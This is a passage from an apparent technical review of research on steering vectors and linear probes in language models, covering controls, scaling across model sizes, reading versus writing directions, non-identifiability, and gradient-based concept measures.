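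They also steered the models towards answering "I don't know". Among questions that a model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, abstentions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. Random directions with the same side effect raised them by 7, 9 and 1 points. Without this control, some of the effect of merely disturbing the model would have counted as an effect of the concept. (In Sahoo and colleagues' small test of reasoning types, random directions did nearly as well as the real one.)

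### Does steering get easier in larger models?

The strength of the push causes a less obvious problem. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) audited four reported parallels between language models and brains, using 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. To steer towards a concept such as Paris, they computed the difference in mean activations between sentences about it and neutral sentences, and added this difference to the model's activations while it read a neutral prompt.

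The first experiment used a common recipe. It kept the vector at its original length, fixed one coefficient and layer, and measured the effect by the probability of the target word's first token. In the Qwen3 series, this effect grew steadily from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which made steerability appear to emerge with scale.

But the same coefficient is a different dose in each model. Across the series, the added vector was between 12% and 27% as long as the activation, with no clear relation to model size. Wu and colleagues therefore scaled the push to the activation:

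h′ = h + c‖h‖ · d/‖d‖

Here d is the concept direction, and c = 0.2 adds a vector one fifth as long as the activation. A larger c can make the output worse. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the Paris direction with c = 0.2 turned a story about a view of a garden into one about a Parisian street. With c = 0.35, the model just repeated "Parisian" and "Paris France".

They also changed the readout to

log p(target words) − log p(control words)

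with Tokyo, for example, as the control for Paris. A concept passed if its own direction raised this contrast, the control concept's direction lowered it, and random directions did not raise it. A push that made all city names more likely would fail. Finally, they chose the layer and strength on some of their 24 concepts and scored the others.

| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
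| Pass rate, fixed layer and strength | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Pass rate, chosen on held-out concepts | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Mean effect, chosen on held-out concepts | 9.4 | 17.2 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 13.1 |

The two sets of pass rates come from different procedures, so only their general patterns are comparable. From the results with fixed settings, someone could easily have reported that steerability collapses in larger models. Under held-out selection, the mean effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% interval −0.11 to +0.73). Wu and colleagues describe this as no detectable trend, but caution that a moderate rise remains possible.

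Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it comes from resampling the concepts and ignores chance differences between the five separately trained models. An ordinary regression on the five mean effects gives an interval of roughly −3.7 to +4.3, so these models provide very little evidence about whether the effect grows or shrinks with scale.

Wu and colleagues say that correcting any one of the units, the readout, or the choice of layer and strength is enough to remove the trend. The result for the readout is borderline. When they changed only the readout and kept the raw units and fixed settings, the slope was +0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62. The trend was no longer significant, but nearly all of the interval was still above zero.

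In the audit, the mean effect of steering was still significantly positive in the whole Qwen3 series and in the five largest models, which had 24 to 72 billion parameters. However, a direction may partly promote words from its own examples. The sentences used to find the Paris direction included "Paris is the capital of France", and the target words included "Paris" and "France". Wu and colleagues suggest repeating the test with the names left out. They also acknowledge that steering vectors of the same relative length may affect some models more than others.

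### Maps, number neurons and lesions

Of the four parallels, only the world map gave the same result in all 17 models. Ridge probes predicted the latitude and longitude of held-out cities with an R² of 0.43–0.68, and shuffling the labels brought this close to zero. Wu and colleagues attribute this consistency to decoding, which doesn't require choosing an intervention strength or selecting neurons. But without an intervention, the result shows only that the coordinates are decodable in many models, not that the models use them. It also lacks a comparison with static word embeddings, so word associations could still explain much of it.

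Wu and colleagues found number neurons with different response shapes depending on how they selected them. They recorded single neurons while the models read "The number is n" for n from 1 to 40. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with n, the activations of the top ones all rose or fell steadily. This was inevitable, because a neuron that peaks at 18 has little linear correlation with n. In every model, ranking by the fit of a quadratic curve revealed neurons whose activation peaked at some number. Their share of the top 30 ranged from zero to 43% across models.

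The result of removing neurons from a network can also depend on how the neurons were chosen. Wu and colleagues looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English and silenced them. When they ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the loss, silencing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but silencing the English neurons hurt English more than Chinese in only 5. When they instead ranked neurons by how strongly they responded to each language, the effect was significant for each language in 7 of the 9 models tested, so the apparent difference between the languages had come from the ranking.

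### Reading a concept and writing its name

A direction can be good for recognising a concept and nearly useless for producing it. Gangloff compared the two roles for mathematical concepts and emotions in two models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The reading vector is the usual concept vector, a difference in means. The writing vector is the direction that most raises the score of the concept's name as an output word:

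writing vector ∝ Jᵀq

Here q is the output vector of the name's first token, adjusted for the model's final rescaling. J describes how, on average, a small change at this layer affects the final activation.

| | Emotions, 7B / 32B | Mathematical concepts, 7B / 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine between reading and writing vectors | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.02–0.03 / 0.01–0.02 |
| Correct name has the highest cosine of twelve | 75% / 78% | 36% / 28% |
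| Median rank of the name when steering with the reading vector | 46–60 / 20–40 | 160–3,800 / 1,900–29,000 |

The second row covers only single-token names. The last row ranks all tokens by how much steering raises their log probability. Steering with the writing vector typically put the name first.

The mathematical vectors separated texts about different concepts moderately well, but barely promoted the concepts' names. When Gangloff let the models generate text, steering worked only in a narrow range of strengths. In the 32-billion-parameter model, adding the vector of a more general structure to texts about a special case had the intended effect on the activations only at 0.15 to 0.55 times the typical activation length. In the smaller model, the range was 0.36 to 0.55. Stronger steering made the text incoherent.

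Even within this range, the text changed little. Gangloff had the model reread its steered text without steering and measured how strongly the activations pointed along the concept vector. On prompts such as "How many seconds are in a week?", a push of 0.55 raised this readout by 0.21 standard deviations. Inserting one sentence about the concept that didn't name it raised the readout by only 0.15. Yet a second language model, asked which of two texts was more about the concept, often detected the inserted sentence but almost never the steering. Measuring along the same vector used for steering can therefore greatly exaggerate how much steering changed the text.

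Steering did have some effect where the concept was already relevant. In texts about a special case, adding the vector for the more general structure raised the frequency of that structure's name from 0.51 to about 0.7 per hundred words. Gangloff suggests that steering works better with emotion vectors because emotional texts differ in tone, which affects most of the next words, while mathematical texts often continue with connectives regardless of the concept.

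The low cosines explain the weak steering, but they aren't evidence that the mathematical vectors misrepresent their concepts. The writing vector is a gradient, so it corresponds to a probe's weights, while the reading vector corresponds to a pattern. Weights and patterns usually point in very different directions, as they did in Mehrafarin and Konstas's comparison of 150 probes. Even the emotion vectors are about 85 degrees from their writing vectors. A concept can also influence a model's reasoning without making the concept's name a more likely output.

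Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* when they asked Gemma 2 2B about invented places such as Norlandia. From the fifth layer on, a linear probe perfectly separated questions about invented things from questions about real ones. But adding the difference in means made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

Galeone and colleagues also built one direction for detecting invented things and another for refusing, both from the output vectors of hand-picked words. The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, and it ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. They take this small, stable value as a signature of the gap between detection and control. But the word lists overlap. Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", while "It" is added to one and subtracted from the other. If the word vectors were otherwise unrelated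 and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11.

They conclude that such an angle does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered. A single direction both detected and controlled whether Gemma wrapped its output in code formatting. That direction was nearly orthogonal to the difference in means for the same behaviour.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Steering doesn't seem to identify one true direction for a concept, because vectors that point in quite different directions can work about equally well. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B from seven kinds of prompt. The cosine similarity between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, depending on the prompts. No kind of prompt gave clearly better vectors on average, and with every kind, steering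 moved about a third of the test cases the wrong way.

Successful steering is not evidence that a direction's angles to other directions mean anything. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a reason. If the later layers do not respond to some vector n, then steering with v and steering with v + n have the same effect. Suppose activations hold three numbers and the later layers ignore the third. If (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) control two separate concepts, then (1, 0, 5) and (0, 1, 5) control the same two. The first pair has a cosine of 0 and the second a cosine of 25/26, or about 0.96, and no steering experiment on this network could determine which angle is right.

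Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments are weaker than this argument. They added random vectors of length 1 to steering vectors whose length they had not standardised, so the change may often have been too small to matter. In one comparison, two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 had similar effects. They take this as evidence that the vectors are equivalent, but the effects could also be similar because neither vector steered the model much.

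Failed steering is also inconclusive. The intervention may be too weak, be applied at the wrong layer, or work only in certain contexts. The model may also represent the behaviour without a single direction for it. Braun's results support this last explanation for some behaviours. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed the same way, and when positive and negative examples were well separated relative to their spread. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), a study of 50 behaviours, found no relation between the size of the difference in activations and the quality of steering (R² = 0.002). The two findings are compatible because groups of examples with very different means can still overlap if the examples vary a lot.

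### Criteria for a concept subspace

An older paper, *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023), sets stricter conditions. It splits each activation into a part inside a proposed concept subspace and a part at right angles to it, and defines four criteria for an ideal split. It measures information using the model's own next-word probabilities instead of training another classifier.

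Their measure also has to deal with correlations. Suppose a text uses "go" only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural. Even if we erased grammatical number perfectly, the verb would still reveal it, so removing all information about number would require erasing the verb too. Guerner and colleagues avoided this by combining the concept part of one activation with the remaining part of another, which breaks the correlation.

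They then tested one-dimensional subspaces found with LEACE, the erasure method that Ying and colleagues later used for truth. A score of 1 is ideal:

| Criterion | Requirement | Verb number, GPT-2 Large | Verb number, Llama 2 | French gender, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | The remaining part has no information about the concept | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Encapsulation | The subspace has all the information about the concept | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
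| Containment | The subspace has no other information | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Stability | The remaining part keeps all other information | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The subspace for verb number contained only about half of the information about number. Yet when Guerner and colleagues replaced its content with content from singular or plural contexts, both English models chose the requested verb form almost as reliably as they normally chose the correct one. The same intervention failed for French gender. Guerner and colleagues conclude that controlling the model's output does not require the exact causal direction, as long as the subspace contains enough of the concept.

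Containment and stability are useful additions to an ordinary steering test because they also measure what happens to everything else. In the three-number example, adding the probe's weights raises the intended concept's score but fails this kind of check because it raises the other concept's score by almost as much.

### Loss gradients during training

Gradients offer a way to measure a model's sensitivity to a subspace without choosing a steering strength. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, through 19 stages of training. For 12 properties, such as part of speech, they fitted one linear probe to the real labels and another to a control task. They then measured the share π of the squared gradients of the next-word loss that lay in each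 probe's subspace. When the two subspaces have the same dimension, their measure, Concept Energy, is

log₂(π_real / π_control)

A value of 1 means the real subspace captures twice as much of the gradient as the control subspace. Without the control, a high share could mean only that any probe tends to find directions the loss is sensitive to.

From step 64 onward, Concept Energy was positive in 87% of measurements in the smaller model and 90% in the larger one. Its earliest clear peak came before the steepest rise in the probe's selectivity for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. Wang and colleagues infer that the loss usually concentrates on a concept's subspace before the concept becomes easy to decode.

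However, the order depends on how Wang and colleagues date the events. Nearly half of the curves have more than one peak, and choosing the earliest peak favours an early date. When they instead used the point at which half of the total positive energy had accumulated, that point came first for only 4 of the 12 properties in each model. They also warn against citing Concept Energy as evidence that a model uses a concept, because a probe's subspace can include correlates of its labels, and the loss may be sensitive to those correlates rather than to the concept.
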